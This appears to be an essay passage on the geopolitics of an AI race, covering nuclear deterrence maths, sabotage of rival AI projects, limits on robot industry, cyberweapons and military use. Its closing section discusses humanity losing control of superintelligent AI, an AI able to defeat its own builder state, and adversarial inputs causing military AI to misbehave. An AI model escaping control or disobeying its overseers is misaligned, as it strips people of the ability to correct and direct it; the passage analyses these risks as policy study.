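*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula from nuclear strategy to show how retaliation discourages a first strike:

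**V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π**

Here V is the smallest prize that would make a strike worthwhile, I is the cost of the strike, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize must be worth at least 122 when the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, and at least 1,020 when the chance is 50 per cent. The paper argues that nothing similar restrains a race for advanced AI, because the winner would dominate the loser completely and have no retaliation to fear. This assumes that AI would make the loser's nuclear weapons useless. If they still worked, the formula would apply.

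A state that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to act before that happened. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any project that threatens to give one state control over the others. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling the training of an AI model to bombing data centres. They think sabotage would be relatively easy, and that the threat of it already restrains the leading powers.

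Sabotage is harder once training has finished, because copies of the model can survive elsewhere, and destroying a whole robot industry would take a major war. The most likely targets also belong to nuclear-armed states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) therefore doubts that the United States or China would attack the other's data centres, but says they might if the other side's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. In the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but held back.

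Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. If the advantage came gradually, other states could build their own AI or interfere. If they expected it to come suddenly and decisively, they would have good reason to attack first. Robot factories would give them plenty of warning, because construction sites and power lines are visible by satellite. In the example above, the leader is only twice its rival's size after three years.

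*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that Aschenbrenner, who favours a race, wants the leader to offer its rivals a deal once it is clearly winning. The leader would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI. But the rivals would have to trust a state that might soon be able to break its promise safely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks at ways to make such a promise believable, such as making sacrifices or accepting limits that a state planning to dominate others would refuse. It also warns that threatened states might think the risk of nuclear war worth taking.

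### Materials, energy and testing

Suppose the leader's robot industry uses 1 per cent of the country's electricity at the start. If the power needed per robot does not fall, by year 5.25 the industry will need more than five times the country's entire present supply. Power stations, cables and transformers would have to double almost as fast as the robots. According to Situational Awareness, China built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. That is far faster than American construction, but much slower than the example requires. China's faster construction also suggests that it might gain more from AI-run factories than the United States, even if American AI were better.

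Davidson and Hadshar doubt that a shortage of materials would stop an industrial explosion. They argue that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people have used materials more efficiently, found substitutes and improved mining. That argument is fair for growth of a few per cent a year over decades, but in wars, when countries needed far more materials within months, shortages repeatedly held up production, even when chemists had found a substitute. New mines now often take ten years or more to open. AI might speed up planning and construction, but ore would still have to be crushed, smelted and transported. Aschenbrenner's billions of drones would also need millions of tonnes of explosive, if each carried a kilogram.

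Weapons also need testing. If each version of a missile must fly before engineers can design the next, and each round of flights takes three months, four rounds take a year however quickly AI produces the designs. Better simulations could reduce the number of rounds, and robot factories could build ten versions to test at once. Both could save a lot of time, but they cannot make propellant age faster or show how an enemy will respond.

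None of these limits would necessarily stop growth. But if they kept the doubling time at two or three years, rivals would have much longer to copy the leader.

### Power that needs few factories

Cyberattacks depend much less on factories. An attacker needs computers, software and a way into the target's network, and can copy a successful program at almost no cost. In 2026, evaluations found that leading AI models could carry out multi-step attacks with little human help, at least on test systems. A country that makes few weapons could therefore gain a new way to harm a large country, if it could build or steal a strong enough model and get the chips to run it.

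Hendrycks and colleagues describe a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure. They class it as a means of "subnuclear dominance" because it would bring great power without neutralizing the victim's nuclear weapons. It would also be a good way to disrupt an industrial explosion. A factory with human workers can often keep going with paper and telephones when its computers fail, but a factory run entirely by AI probably could not.

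Cyber power also has limits. Defenders can use AI to find and repair the flaws an attacker would exploit, and an attacker who has used a method once may not be able to use it again. Armed forces can keep their most important systems off public networks, which makes attacks on them harder but not impossible. Engineers can often restore a damaged network within days or weeks. Even a very successful cyberattack cannot occupy territory, so the attacker would still need an army to take advantage of it. A state could gain a lead in cyber operations years before it had robot factories, but that lead might last only until its rivals next repaired their systems.

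### The chain, link by link

| Link | What AI would loosen | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| National output | Shortages of workers and skills | Energy, materials, time to build |
| Share for war | Food for workers, administration | The decision to arm |
| Conversion to weapons | Retraining, planning | Explosives and other special parts |
| Output per unit of resources | Slow learning, bad scheduling | Physical testing, wasteful orders |
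| Use in battle | Training, coordination | Distance, enemy responses, war aims |

Labour would change most. Robots could work the second shifts that wartime Germany could not staff, and an AI system could pass what one robot had learned to all the others. Robots would need electricity and fuel, but not food. A country that used them to farm and make weapons would avoid most of the hunger that mobilisation caused in the First World War.

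The share of output available for war could also rise sharply. Suppose an economy produces 100 and its people consume 80, which leaves 20 for the armed forces. If robots raised output to 1,000 and consumption doubled to 160, the government could spend 840 on war, provided it built no new factories. The military share would rise from 20 to 84 per cent. Income per head would then matter less as a separate advantage, because any state with enough robots could mobilise like a rich one.

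Factories would be easier to convert if their robots were flexible, because a general-purpose robot may need only new instructions to make a different product. But early robot factories might be as specialised as Willow Run, because specialised machines are usually cheaper for making large numbers of the same thing. Factories with flexible robots would still need the right materials, such as explosive for filling shells.

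AI would also help forces fight. It could coordinate units and replace badly trained conscripts with competent machines, removing a weakness that did Iraq great harm. But opponents would adapt, as armies did to artillery in the First World War. A government fighting with robots would lose fewer of its own people, so voters might tolerate a war like Vietnam for longer, but the people it was trying to rule could still refuse to give in.

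### Would the state control its AI?

All of these arguments for dominance assume that the AI does what its government wants. Amadori and colleagues find that experts who expect the first state with superintelligence to dominate the world disagree mainly on this point with those who expect humanity to lose control of the technology. The two groups largely agree about how powerful it would be.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would make a loss of control more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is. An AI system able to defeat a superpower would also threaten the state that built it. Its abilities would have to grow very quickly to give that state a decisive lead, and such rapid growth would leave its developers the least time to check it. Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion about racing. He argues that a leader two years ahead could stop for six months to make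 its AI safer without losing its lead, while one only two months ahead could not. A large lead would help only if the leader did stop and its rivals were really that far behind.

Control matters in less extreme cases too. If engineers cannot tell whether an AI system will follow orders in battle, commanders will have to keep people checking its decisions, and their forces will lose some of the speed that made AI attractive. An enemy might also find an input that makes the system misbehave. Every copy could have the same weakness, so a whole force might fail at once.

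Even if a state kept control of its AI, its people could still lose control of their rulers. In past wars, governments needed soldiers to fight, farmers to sell food and workers to turn up, as Russia's rulers found in 1917. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with robot police and soldiers would no longer have to fear coups or revolts. Katzke and Futerman think democracies face this danger too, because whoever controlled an AI system able to defeat foreign armies would also have great power at home.
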